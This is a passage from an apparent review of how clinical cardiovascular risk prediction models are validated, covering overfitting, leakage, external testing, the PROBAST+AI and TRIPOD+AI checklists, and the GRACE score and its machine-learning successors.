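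Suppose those researchers had also recorded 20 useless facts, such as whether a patient's record number is even, each true of half the patients. By chance, the fact that looked most useful would be true of about 18 of the 27 patients with an event, instead of 13 or 14. Its AUROC would be about 0.58 in this cohort and 0.50 in any other. With 2,700 events, the best of the 20 would have an AUROC of only about 0.51. A model that combined several such facts would show a larger gain in the original cohort and lose all of it elsewhere.

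Erdoğan and colleagues ran into this problem. Their first version used about 20 candidate inputs and had unstable weights, so they cut the list to nine before testing anything at the second hospital. They also fixed the settings of nine of the ten algorithms in advance, because searching for the best settings is another way of fitting noise. Three of the models were penalized regressions, which pull every weight towards zero unless the data strongly support it.

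### Choosing the best model on the test data

At the second hospital, which had 378 patients and 38 events, the ten models had AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.738. The comparator, AUB-HAS2, had an AUROC of 0.690. It is a score from the American University of Beirut based on a few facts such as age, anemia and whether the operation is an emergency. Reporting only the best model, naive Bayes, would have given an apparent gain of 0.048.

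The ten models averaged 0.694, though, which is close to the score. When ten equally good models are tested on 38 events, one will look best by luck. Each AUROC here has a standard error of about 0.04. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of ten would be about 0.06 too high on average. Models tested on the same patients share much of their sampling error, so the true excess is smaller, perhaps 0.02 or 0.03. That is still more than many of the gains developers report over guideline scores.

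Erdoğan and colleagues avoided the mistake by reporting all ten models and concluding that none was significantly better than AUB-HAS2. Different models also did best on their other measures. Naive Bayes gave no patient at the second hospital a risk above 7.2%, so at a 10% threshold it flagged nobody and had zero net benefit.

In *Cardiovascular risk assessment enhanced by automated machine learning in a multi-phase study*, the researchers correctly kept the second dataset out of training, but then left out any model with an AUROC below 0.7 on it. The lowest remaining AUROC was 0.72. Readers can't treat those results as evidence that the method works on new data, because the researchers had removed the models that performed poorly on the second dataset. C-hacking, which means reporting whichever C-index looks best, inflates results in the same way.

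The remedy is to choose the final model using only development data and then test it once on the external data. If researchers use the external data to choose the model, they need a third set of patients to measure how well it performs.

### Information from the outcome

Leakage usually means that information from the test data has reached the model during development. This happens if one patient's records are in both the training and test sets, or if researchers fill in missing values with averages from all the patients before splitting the data. Erdoğan and colleagues prevented the second problem by calculating every average at the first hospital and using it unchanged at the second.

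A model can also learn from inputs that reveal the outcome. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from a year of prescriptions, and for some patients that year runs a few days past the heart attack. Doctors prescribe the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel after a heart attack, so the model will learn that clopidogrel predicts one. This will make the model look accurate on those records, but the pattern won't help a doctor, who has to estimate the patient's risk before the heart attack.

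Testing at another hospital may not expose this mistake. If doctors there also prescribe clopidogrel after heart attacks and the researchers use the same faulty dates, the model will do well again. It will fail only when used on patients whose later treatment isn't already in their records. Readers therefore need to check when each input was recorded, however many hospitals the model has been tested in.

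### Referrals, coding and equipment

A hospital's patients depend on who sends them there. In PERICARE, both hospitals supplied patients whom doctors had referred for a heart assessment before surgery, but the two groups were very different:

| | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 707 | 378 |
| Median age | 65 | 72 |
| Emergency surgery | 15.8% | 48.7% |
| Earlier heart attack | 18.0% | 7.1% |
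| Event within 30 days | 3.8% | 10.1% |

All ten models predicted too few events at the second hospital, where the observed number was 1.6 to 2.3 times the predicted number. One reason may be that the nine inputs didn't include emergency surgery. It was fairly rare at the training hospital, so leaving it out mattered little there, but nearly half the patients at the second hospital were emergencies. AUB-HAS2, which includes emergency surgery, underestimated events by a smaller factor of 1.5.

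Referrals can also distort how much weight a model gives a predictor. Suppose surgeons refer patients to a heart clinic either because they have had a heart attack or because they look frail. The clinic's patients without a previous heart attack will then be unusually frail, so a model trained there may learn that a previous heart attack hardly raises risk. Such a model would underestimate that effect at a hospital that refers everyone.

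Health records also differ between hospitals. Many databases treat an unrecorded illness as absent, so the meaning of "no diabetes" depends on how thoroughly local doctors enter codes. If doctors at one hospital measure troponin only when they are worried, a model can learn that having any result is a bad sign, which isn't true at a hospital that tests every patient. The review of kidney injury models also suggests differences in laboratory reference ranges and clinical workflows as reasons for the falls it found. Models that read scans or heart tracings are also affected by differences in how manufacturers' machines process the signal.

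Flexible models are more prone to this shrinkage than a short points table, because they can use any pattern that predicts events locally. A score with six items can fit few patterns specific to one hospital.

### Results that never appear

Journals and researchers prefer positive results, so published gains are, on average, larger than the true ones. Suppose many teams test models whose true gain over the guideline score is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.015, and only teams with a statistically significant gain publish. To reach significance, a team must observe a gain of at least 0.029, which about one in ten will do by chance. The average published gain will then be about 0.036, more than three times the true one. When others repeat those studies, the gain will seem to shrink even if the models and patients are the same.

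Xiang and colleagues looked for publication bias among regression models used after heart attacks and found no sign of it. Their test checks for a shortage of small studies with poor results, so it can't detect models that a team tried but left out of its paper, or external validations that nobody carried out.

Many prediction models have not been externally validated. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* found that 21.6% of the models it reviewed had been, and none of those used machine learning. Who tests a model also matters, since its developers would like it to succeed. *Risk prediction models for cancer therapy related cardiac dysfunction* counted 44 external validations of 24 models that predict heart damage from cancer treatment. It identified 13 as coming from the study or group that had developed the model and seven as coming from separate groups.

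### Why the guideline score has no home advantage

When a team compares its new model with QRISK3 or GRACE in its own hospital's records, only the model has been fitted to that hospital's patients. The score's weights were fixed years earlier on other patients, so they can't reflect noise in the hospital's data and weren't adjusted to its referrals, coding or event rate. Part of the gap between them therefore comes from testing the model where it was developed, and that part disappears when both are tested at a third site.

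Guideline scores have also passed a selection that new models haven't. A 2016 review that Kastrati and colleagues cite counted 473 external validations of cardiovascular models, yet guidelines recommend only a few of the models. Even so, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in validations around the world, the American scores often need adjustment for local populations.

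Researchers can use the guideline score to work out why a model's performance fell in a new cohort. If both tools lose the same amount of performance, the cause is probably the new patients or the way their events were recorded, since the score was not fitted to the original cohort. If the model loses more than the score, the extra loss is the advantage the model had from being tested in the cohort it was developed on.

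*A machine learning model for predicting ischemic and bleeding risk* (Iftikhar, 2026) tests a boosted-tree model in patients who have had a narrowed heart artery widened and are taking two anti-clotting drugs. The model predicts ischemic events (heart attack, blocked stent, stroke or cardiovascular death) and major bleeds. Iftikhar trained it on 4,812 patients in the United Arab Emirates, of whom 512 had an ischemic event and 347 a major bleed. The external test used 3,406 patients from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database that includes many people who were in intensive care, with 421 ischemic events and 389 bleeds. Iftikhar compared the model with two scores that doctors use to decide how long to continue the drugs.

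| Tool | Ischemic events: Emirates / US | Bleeding: Emirates / US |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| PRECISE-DAPT score | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| DAPT score | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.66 |

Every AUROC fell by 0.03, so the model's lead didn't shrink. At face value, this is the result developers hope for, and 421 events are enough to make it fairly precise.

The trees' lead of 0.14 over PRECISE-DAPT is uncertain until someone else repeats the test, because other numbers in the paper raise doubts about it. A regression given the same inputs as the trees reached 0.82 for bleeding in the Emirates but only 0.58 for ischemic events, far below either points score. That suggests a fault in the regression or something odd in the data. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. With the reported sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 78%, the trees would have correctly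 flagged about 320 American patients and wrongly flagged about 657. Those counts give an F1 score of 0.46, but the paper reports 0.58.

*Multimodal artificial intelligence for cross-population prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events*, an abstract from June 2026, reports even better results. Its model combines heart ultrasound, ECG and blood tests, and had external AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.92 in a study of 12,845 people with 1,624 events. This narrow range is surprising because the cohorts include both research volunteers and intensive care patients, and two of the five cohorts lacked some of the inputs.

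### Two ECG models that lost accuracy

A model trained on a large dataset can still perform worse in another cohort. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict deaths and cardiovascular disease from the raw ECG signal. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a review by Musa and Musa (2026), reports that they used 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,539 patients at a Boston hospital. The C-index fell from 0.696 in Boston to 0.643 in UK Biobank for atherosclerotic events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and from 0.787 to 0.768 for heart failure.

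Measured from 0.5, the level of chance, Sau and colleagues' network lost 27% of its ranking ability for atherosclerotic events and 7% for heart failure between Boston and UK Biobank. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop, given the number of training patients. The Boston patients had an ECG because a doctor wanted one, while UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier and closer in age, which makes them harder to rank. That should lower both results, but it doesn't explain why one fell much further. An ECG may show strain on the heart muscle, which leads to heart failure, more reliably than it shows narrowed arteries. The network still did better than traditional risk scores in both places, so part of its gain held in UK Biobank.

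PreOpNet, a neural network that reads ECGs taken before an operation, had a larger fall. Its AUROC for major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days was 0.77 in its developers' test patients and 0.675 (95% interval 0.649 to 0.701) in 6,098 surgical patients at University Hospital Basel. All the Basel patients were at high risk, which must account for some of the drop. Six of the 13 studies of ECG models that Musa and Musa reviewed had only an internal validation.

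### A ladder of tests

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal, internal-external and external validation. In practice, researchers can choose from at least five tests, each harder to pass than the one before.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random split: hold back some patients for testing | Severe overfitting | Anything peculiar to the hospital, because both groups share it |
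| Cross-validation or bootstrap: rebuild the model many times on different samples | Overfitting, measured more precisely | The same local peculiarities |
| Later patients: train on earlier years and test on later ones | Changes in treatment, coding and event rates | Local referral habits and equipment that haven't changed |
| Leaving out one hospital at a time | Differences between hospitals, and how much results vary | Habits shared by the whole network, such as one records system |
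| Other countries | Differences in disease rates, health care and record-keeping | Inputs that reveal the outcome, if both countries record them the same way |

A random split wastes data. If Erdoğan and colleagues had held back 30% of the patients at their first hospital, the test set would have included only about eight events. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the patients into, say, five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has been the test set. Every patient is then used for both training and testing, but no patient is tested with a model that was trained on their data.

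The bootstrap estimates how much a model's performance is overstated when it is tested on the patients used to build it. Researchers draw a random sample of those patients, allowing repeats, and use it to rebuild the model. They measure the rebuilt model's C-index in that sample and in the original patients. After several hundred rounds, they subtract the average difference, called the optimism, from the original model's C-index. This works only if each round repeats every step, including the choice of inputs. If researchers choose the inputs once, using all the patients, and repeat only the final fit, they will underestimate the optimism.

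These two methods cannot detect a problem shared by all the patients. *Association of the C-reactive protein–triglyceride–glucose index* describes a model that predicts cardiovascular disease in survivors of rectal cancer. Its AUROC was 0.718 in the patients used to build it, 0.704 after the bootstrap correction and 0.649 in UK Biobank. The bootstrap correction accounted for only a fifth of the total drop.

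Internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one hospital at a time, suits large databases that cover many sites. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) applied it to large datasets of this kind in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*. With 20 hospitals, researchers train on 19, test on the twentieth and repeat this for each hospital. The spread of the 20 results is often more useful than their average. If the C-index ranges from 0.62 to 0.80, a new hospital can't assume it will get the average of 0.72. Researchers can still train the final model on all the patients.

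A model's performance can vary between populations, and one external validation shows only one of the possible results. *Risk prediction in patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* describes LIFE-Preserved, a model for people whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly. Its developers tested it in two clinical trials, in 15,795 patients from English NHS records, in American veterans and in another registry. Where the average predicted risk was off, they corrected it with a single multiplier. Testing in several populations shows how often a model needs adjusting.

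### How many events an external validation needs

The rule of thumb of 100 to 200 events comes from the need for precision. When events are much rarer than non-events, the standard error of an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 is very roughly

SE ≈ 0.25/√(number of events)

The 95% interval is therefore about ±0.08 with 38 events, ±0.05 with 100 and ±0.025 with 400.

The ratio of observed to expected events is uncertain for the same reason. When events are rare, the limits of its 95% interval are roughly the ratio divided and multiplied by e^(1.96/√events). This factor is 1.37 with 38 events, 1.22 with 100 and 1.10 with 400. In PERICARE, the boosted trees had a ratio of 1.79 at the second hospital, with an interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. So 38 events were enough to show that the model's predicted risks were too low there, but too few to estimate precisely by how much.

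A study needs many events to show that a model ranks patients better than a guideline score. PERICARE's boosted trees beat AUB-HAS2 by 0.017, with a *p*-value of 0.60, which implies a standard error of about 0.032. The standard error would have to be about 0.007 to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02. With the same two tools, that would take nearly 800 events, about 20 times as many as the study had. Naive Bayes gained 0.048, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.13. PERICARE therefore did not show that machine learning is better, but it was too small to rule out a useful gain.

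### PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI

Two checklists help readers find these problems. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which replaced a 2015 version, lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. A paper can follow the checklist and still describe a weak study, but readers can then see the weakness. They can do so in PERICARE, where the researchers report the 27 training events and the failure of their first version.

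*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the study itself. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A reader answers each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information, then rates each area as a low, high or unclear concern. A single "no" doesn't automatically make an area a high concern. Readers also judge whether the patients, inputs and outcome match their intended use.

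Development and testing get separate ratings because how well a model was built does not determine whether its test is trustworthy. The development rating covers quality, and the test rating covers risk of bias, meaning the danger that the reported performance is systematically wrong.

*Development of a MACE risk prediction model based on CCTA-derived quantitative parameters* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. Its regression model uses eight measurements from CT scans of the heart's arteries, such as plaque length and the amount of calcium, to predict major adverse cardiovascular events within a year in people with coronary artery disease. The AUROC was 0.936 in the 280 patients used to build the model, 46 of whom had an event, and 0.932 in 288 patients from three other Chinese hospitals, 91 of whom had one. The table applies some of the PROBAST+AI questions to the study.

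| Question, in brief | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are the patients representative? | Probably no | All of them had also had an invasive angiogram, so doctors already suspected serious disease |
| Did the people judging outcomes not know the inputs? | Probably no | 41 of the 46 events were procedures or readmissions for unstable angina, and doctors who have seen a worrying scan are more likely to order both |
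| Was the time between scan and outcome suitable? | Probably no | Follow-up ended on December 31, 2023, but the other hospitals enrolled patients until May 2024 |
| Were there enough events to build the model? | No | 46 events for 14 candidate inputs, or 3.3 each |
| Did the test go beyond the development patients? | Yes | The researchers used the bootstrap and three other hospitals |
| Were there enough events to test it? | Probably no | 91 events, of which 15 were deaths or heart attacks |

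These answers suggest high concern about how the researchers built the model and a high risk of bias in the 0.932 result. The second row matters most for a doctor. If a severe narrowing on the scan leads to a procedure, and the procedure counts as an event, the model partly predicts what doctors will do about the scan. The other hospitals work the same way, so the external validation can't correct for this.

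Simple checks raise further doubts. In the development patients, plaque length alone had an AUROC of 0.823 and the calcium score 0.808. At the other hospitals these fell to 0.483 and 0.538, close to chance, yet the model that relies on them lost only 0.004. The formula also can't be right as printed. It gives a risk of practically 100% for a patient with the average measurements of those who had no event, so its weights must be for different units from those in the paper's tables. The average age, height and body mass index also match between the two cohorts to the second decimal place, both for patients with events and for those without, which suggests a copying error. Gao and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and advise caution. Readers should not take 0.932 as evidence that the model works elsewhere.

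### Does a local model need to travel?

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients, uses it only for them and keeps checking it could reasonably question whether results from another country matter. Validation elsewhere can't show that the model works at that hospital, and a model that fits local patients might be better for them than one that does fairly well everywhere. Evidence that guideline scores often need local adjustment supports this argument, as does the finding that Gulati and colleagues' models improved once adapted to new patients.

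But most hospitals have too few events to do it. PERICARE's training hospital recorded 27 events in 28 months, or about 12 a year. At that rate, it would need more than eight years to collect 100 events for a single test, and about 13 years to collect ten events for each of the 15 terms in its models. By then, surgery and drug treatment would have changed.

Monitoring would be slow too. If a model correctly predicted 12 events a year, chance alone could put the actual number anywhere from about 6 to 19. The hospital would notice fairly soon if the true risk had doubled, but a 25% rise could go unnoticed for years. Retraining could even make the model worse, because it would learn to underestimate the risk of patients like those whose events doctors had prevented.

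A model used only at the hospital that built it can still have inflated results. The hospital may have overfitted it, chosen the best of ten models on the test data or included an input that reveals the outcome. At a minimum, the hospital has to test the finished model on later patients. A model that depends on local practices can also fail there when those practices change, for instance when the laboratory buys a different troponin test or surgeons start referring everyone. Testing it at another hospital would reveal that weakness before the change.

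The argument is much stronger for a large health system. QRISK3, built from the records of almost eight million people in England, is in effect a local model for a whole country. Hospital networks with hundreds of thousands of patients could also build their own models, and test whether they work across sites by leaving out one hospital at a time.

For a smaller hospital, adjusting an existing score or model is usually safer than building a new one. Gulati and colleagues adapted their models to the trial patients in three steps and measured the share that had a lower net benefit than treating everyone or nobody at some threshold in their range. That share was 91% before any correction, 73% after correcting only the average risk, 53% after also correcting the calibration slope, and 48% after re-estimating every weight. They made and tested these corrections on the same patients, so the true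 improvements would be somewhat smaller, especially for the last step, which has the most numbers to estimate. Most of the benefit came from correcting two numbers, which takes far fewer events than training a new model.

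## The GRACE score and its machine-learning successors

Researchers have tested how well GRACE ranks patients by risk and how accurate its predicted risks are, rebuilt it with machine learning, and run two randomized trials of care guided by the GRACE score. The evidence therefore covers a guideline score and the models meant to replace it, from the first C-index to the effect on patients.

### What GRACE decides

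The GRACE score comes from a registry that enrolled patients with heart attacks and unstable angina until 2009. According to *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography*, the first version appeared in 2003, drew on 11,389 patients and estimated the risk of dying in hospital. GRACE 1.0 and 2.0 used other parts of the registry. They estimate the risk of death, or of either death or another heart attack, over longer periods. All the versions for use on arrival have the same eight inputs but weight them differently.

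Patients with ST elevation need an emergency procedure whatever their score. GRACE matters most for patients without ST elevation, because their doctors can choose how soon to do an angiogram. American and European guidelines treat a score above 140 as one of the high-risk signs that justify invasive treatment within 24 hours. NICE instead uses a predicted six-month mortality above 3.0%, and allows 72 hours.

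Molenaar, Selder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validation of machine learning-based risk stratification scores* that the registry behind the GRACE score predates the widespread use of drug-eluting stents, which release a drug that helps keep the artery open. The score still ranks patients by risk fairly well. In a large Hungarian registry, *External validation of the GRACE risk score in patients with myocardial infarction* found an AUROC of about 0.8 for each of three prediction horizons, with slightly better calibration at three years than over shorter periods.

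### Why women got their own model

GRACE 2.0 was developed and validated mostly in men. In *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score*, Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues (2022) tested it in 420,781 British and Swiss patients with non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome and found that it underestimated women's risk of dying in hospital. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Sex-Specific Evaluation and Redevelopment of GRACE Score in NSTE-ACS* (2022), the score tended to misclassify women as low-to-intermediate risk, which put them among the patients who can wait for an angiogram.

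One likely reason is creatinine, the blood marker that GRACE uses for kidney function. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average. The same level therefore usually means worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, but a score that ignores sex gives both patients the same points.

*Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* introduced GRACE 3.0, which adds sex to the eight older inputs and uses separate boosted-tree models for men and women. A regression with one extra term for sex would multiply every woman's odds of death by the same factor, whereas separate models can also give creatinine, age or a fast pulse a different effect in women. In an external cohort, GRACE 3.0 had an AUROC of 0.91 for men (95% interval 0.89 to 0.92) and 0.87 for women (0.84 to 0.89).

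GRACE 3.0 still ranks patients by risk more accurately among men than among women. That doesn't necessarily mean it is a worse model for women, because women are older on average when they have a heart attack, and patients closer in age are harder to rank. Calibration by sex is a better guide to whether women would get the wrong treatment, and GRACE 3.0 was well calibrated.

GRACE 3.0 moved women into the high-risk group, and the researchers called the change clinically relevant. The number of women moved would show how many treatment decisions might change. Whether the new decisions would be better depends on the death rate among the women whom only GRACE 3.0 rates as high-risk.

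### Results by sex, age and ethnic group

An overall result can conceal an error of this kind completely. In this invented example, a score predicts an average risk of 4% for both sexes:

| | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7,000 | 280 | 245 | 0.88 |
| Women | 3,000 | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 395 | 0.99 |

If the errors are proportional, a woman with a predicted risk of 2.6% has a true risk of about 3.3% and would not get early angiography under a 3% rule, while a man with a predicted risk of 3.3% has a true risk of 2.9% and would get it. A paper that reported only the last row would describe the calibration as nearly perfect.

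Reporting by sex alone isn't enough either. Because the women are older, a score that underestimates risk in everyone over 80 will look biased against women even if its errors are the same for men and women of the same age. Results for each sex within age bands would distinguish errors related to age from errors related to sex, which need different corrections.

A validation study also needs enough events in each subgroup. Molenaar and colleagues tested GRACE 3.0 at a hospital in Amsterdam and found a C-index of 0.89 in 1,982 men and 0.93 in 748 women. The interval for women runs from 0.79 to 0.98, which is too wide to show that the earlier gap has reversed. If women died at the same rate as the whole group, there were only about 19 deaths among them.

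Evidence by ethnic group is thinner still. *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023) reports UKGRIS, an English trial of care guided by GRACE. About 90% of its 3,050 patients were white. At the trial's overall rate, about ten of the other 301 would have died of cardiovascular causes within a year, too few to learn much from. The researchers planned analyses by age, sex and frailty, among other things, but not by ethnic group. A reliable answer would have to come from national registries, which have enough patients if hospitals record ethnicity well.

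### The study in ten countries

The 2025 study by Wenzl and colleagues included 609,063 patients treated between January 2005 and June 2024. The researchers tested the GRACE 3.0 model for death in hospital and their one-year model on patients from Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, Denmark, Spain, the Netherlands and Czechia.

Across those seven countries, the AUROC was 0.90 for death in hospital (0.89 to 0.91) and 0.84 for death within a year (0.82 to 0.86). Death within a year is probably harder to predict because the inputs describe how ill the patient is on arrival. A very low blood pressure strongly predicts death in the next few days, but some patients die months later of cancer or a fall, and the model has no inputs that measure those risks.

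Both models were well calibrated and appeared clinically useful in decision curve analysis. This is a strong result because many cardiac risk models lose accuracy outside the data used to develop them. It is also much more reliable than any result a single hospital could produce.

Both models also ranked patients better than GRACE 2.0 did. As with the heart surgery models, a comparison with a refitted regression would show how much of the gain required machine learning. Here, the regression would have separate weights for each sex.

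All ten countries are in Europe. Good results in seven health systems make it more likely that GRACE 3.0 would work in another, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in countries where patients reach hospital much later or where few can have an angiogram.

### Who gains from an early angiogram

Doctors who use GRACE to decide when to do an angiogram assume that the patients most likely to die also gain most from having it early. But, as with statins, the treatment may not cut everyone's risk by the same proportion. A frail 85-year-old with failing kidneys has a high GRACE score but may die of something that opening an artery can't prevent, while a 50-year-old with a low score and a severe narrowing might gain a great deal from early treatment.

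Wenzl and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict the benefit itself. They used VERDICT, a Danish trial that randomly assigned patients to early or delayed angiography and followed them for a median of 4.3 years. The outcome combined death from any cause, another heart attack, and hospital admission for heart failure or for chest pain from poor blood flow that drugs couldn't control. They developed the model in some of the trial's hospitals and tested it in others.

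Among patients with a high predicted benefit, early angiography lowered the rate of these events by 40% (hazard ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.41 to 0.88). Among the rest, it made no clear difference (1.06, 0.80 to 1.40). A test for whether the two effects differ gave *p* = 0.014. Wenzl and colleagues conclude that current treatment strategies may miss some of the patients who benefit.

The finding is promising but rests on few events, roughly 100 in the high-benefit group and 200 in the other, judging by the width of the intervals. The ratio of the two hazard ratios is about 0.57, with an interval from about 0.35 to 0.91, so the true difference could be large or quite small.

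Benefit is harder to validate than risk because nobody can observe it in a single patient. Researchers can check a predicted risk of 20% by collecting patients with that prediction and counting the events. Checking a predicted benefit of five percentage points this way would require seeing the same patient's outcome both with and without early treatment, and only one of those outcomes ever occurs. The usual C-index can't be calculated either, because it needs pairs of patients whose observed benefits can be ranked.

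Researchers can only compare groups, and that uses up patients quickly. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 20% risk with delayed angiography and a 15% risk with early angiography:

- If all of them wait, the study estimates the 20% risk to within about ±2.5 points.
- If half go early, it estimates the five-point benefit to within about ±4.7 points.
- If researchers then split the patients in two by predicted benefit and ask whether the halves differ, the margin grows to about ±9.4 points.

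Getting that last margin back down to ±4.7 would take 4,000 patients.

Hospital records contain many more patients than that, but doctors decide which of them are treated early. *Objective risk assessment vs standard care for acute coronary syndromes* (Gullick, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence that lower-risk patients more often receive early invasive treatment. In such records, patients treated early would do better than those treated late partly because they were healthier to begin with. The evidence therefore has to come from randomized trials, which are few. The benefit model was tested in hospitals that shared a country, a period and a protocol with its training hospitals, so its test was weaker than the one the risk models passed in seven countries.

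The outcome measure could also have favoured early angiography, because patients and doctors knew who was waiting and admission for chest pain depends partly on a doctor's judgement. Wenzl and colleagues propose using the model to refine future trials, which seems the right use for now. Other completed trials of early angiography would be an obvious place to test it again.

### PRAISE and the Dutch test

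PRAISE is a machine-learning model that predicts death, further heart attacks and major bleeding in patients who have had a heart attack or unstable angina. D'Ascenzo and colleagues published it in *The Lancet* in 2021, with a C-index of 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) for death within a year in an external cohort. Its 25 inputs include the patient's medical history, how well the heart pumps, the state of the arteries and five kinds of drug treatment. Several of these are known only after the angiogram, so PRAISE can help plan care after the hospital stay but can't help decide when to do the angiogram.

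Molenaar and colleagues compared both PRAISE and GRACE 3.0 with GRACE 2.0 in patients at an Amsterdam university hospital up to 2021, all of whom had received a stent.

| Tool | Outcome | Patients (deaths) | C-index (95% interval) | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE 3.0 | Death in hospital, no ST elevation | 2,759 (71) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.94) | −0.19 |
| GRACE 2.0 | Same | Same | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.91) | −0.31 |
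| PRAISE | Death within a year, hospital survivors | 4,347 (145) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | −0.56 |
| GRACE 2.0 | Same | Same | 0.78 (0.73 to 0.82) | −1.12 |

GRACE 3.0 performed almost exactly as it had before, and its lead of 0.04 over GRACE 2.0 was statistically significant. It also had the higher net benefit at every threshold up to 30%. Both scores slightly overestimated risk, based on their intercepts. If the error was the same across the range, patients with a predicted risk of 3% had a true risk of about 2.5% under GRACE 3.0 and 2.2% under GRACE 2.0. The intervals around the two intercepts overlap, so the evidence that GRACE 3.0 ranks patients better is stronger than the evidence that it is better calibrated.

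PRAISE lost about 40% of its ranking ability above chance (0.5) and did no better than the eight-item GRACE score. The Dutch researchers suggest this was because patients in the original study had better kidney and heart function, two of the model's most important inputs, and they recommend retraining it. But in a test of 6,412 Asian patients, PRAISE had a slightly higher net benefit than GRACE 2.0.

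Missing data may also have hurt PRAISE. Left ventricular ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, was missing for 61% of the Dutch patients, so the researchers had to estimate it. In the 1,174 patients with complete records, PRAISE had a C-index of 0.79 and good calibration. But those patients had a higher death rate, 5% against 3.3%, so they weren't typical. A hospital that doesn't measure ejection fraction in most patients would get a C-index closer to 0.75.

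The table's one-year comparison also makes GRACE 2.0's calibration look worse beside PRAISE than it would in normal use. To match the way PRAISE was developed, the researchers excluded the 124 patients who died in hospital, but GRACE 2.0's one-year risk starts at admission and includes those deaths. Counting them would raise one-year mortality from 3.3% to about 6.0% and remove roughly half of GRACE 2.0's apparent overestimate.

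The test of GRACE 3.0 was also limited to patients who had already had the procedure whose timing GRACE is meant to guide. Molenaar and colleagues note that doctors may hesitate to perform it on the patients at highest risk, so some of the people for whom the score matters most were probably missing. The researchers also used the patients' later deaths to help estimate missing inputs, which is common in research but impossible when treating a patient. This doesn't seem to have inflated GRACE 3.0's results much, since they were similar in patients with complete data.

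### The models presented in November 2026

Researchers at the same Amsterdam medical center presented a newer project, PERISCOPE, at a European Society of Cardiology meeting in Basel in November 2026. Zazoom's *Infarto l'IA calcola chi rischia di morire nei sei mesi dopo l'angioplastica* (2026), which carries a report from the Italian news agency AGI, describes models that predict death in hospital and within six months of a heart attack. The researchers used three databases with more than 164,000 patients in total and found the models more accurate than the scores that guidelines recommend.

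Zazoom names none of those scores and gives no C-index or calibration result, so it provides no figure to compare with GRACE. The patients also differ, because PERISCOPE covers heart attacks with ST elevation, which doctors treat with an emergency procedure whatever the predicted risk. Its predictions could guide monitoring, discharge or follow-up, but not the decision GRACE is mainly used for. A useful comparison would test the models against GRACE's in-hospital and six-month versions in the same patients and check calibration at each horizon.

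### Two trials of care guided by GRACE

Two trials, unlike the studies described so far, changed patients' treatment by randomly assigning hospitals to use GRACE or continue usual care. Randomizing hospitals rather than patients makes sense because a doctor who has learned to use the score for one patient is unlikely to forget it when treating the next.

| | AGRIS, Australia | UKGRIS, England |
|---|---|---|
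| Hospitals | 24 | 42, in 38 groups |
| Patients | 2,318 | 3,050 |
| Who took part | Heart attack (with or without ST elevation) or unstable angina | Suspected heart attack without ST elevation, or unstable angina |
| Invasive treatment, GRACE / usual care | 92% / 84% | Within 72 hours, if recommended: 56.5% / 51.1% |
| Recommended care overall | No difference in drugs or rehabilitation referral | 77.3% / 75.3% |
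| Events within 12 months | No difference in deaths or heart attacks | 34.0% / 36.2% |

In AGRIS, staff filled in a paper form that combined GRACE with CRUSADE, a bleeding risk score, and linked the results to recommended treatments. More patients in these hospitals had invasive treatment (odds ratio 2.26, 95% interval 1.30 to 3.96). Gullick and colleagues mention higher rates in younger, lower-risk patients, while Gale and colleagues describe an increase in higher-risk patients. The researchers stopped the trial after 4.5 years because an interim analysis showed it was unlikely to find a difference.

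UKGRIS ran from March 2017 to December 2019. Its main clinical outcome combined cardiovascular death, another heart attack, new heart failure and readmission for cardiovascular disease. The hazard ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.16), so the result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in hazard to a 16% increase. Cardiovascular death occurred in 3.3% of patients with GRACE and 3.5% without, and quality of life and days in hospital were also similar.

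One explanation the researchers offer is that usual care was already good. In UKGRIS, 95% of eligible patients received aspirin and 92.5% a statin, so a score could hardly raise those figures. Australian hospitals also did better than expected and had few events. ACC's *Australian GRACE Risk Intervention Study* (2019) adds that a third of the patients in AGRIS had ST elevation, and the score doesn't guide early angiography for them. But UKGRIS excluded such patients and still found no effect, so this can't be the full explanation.

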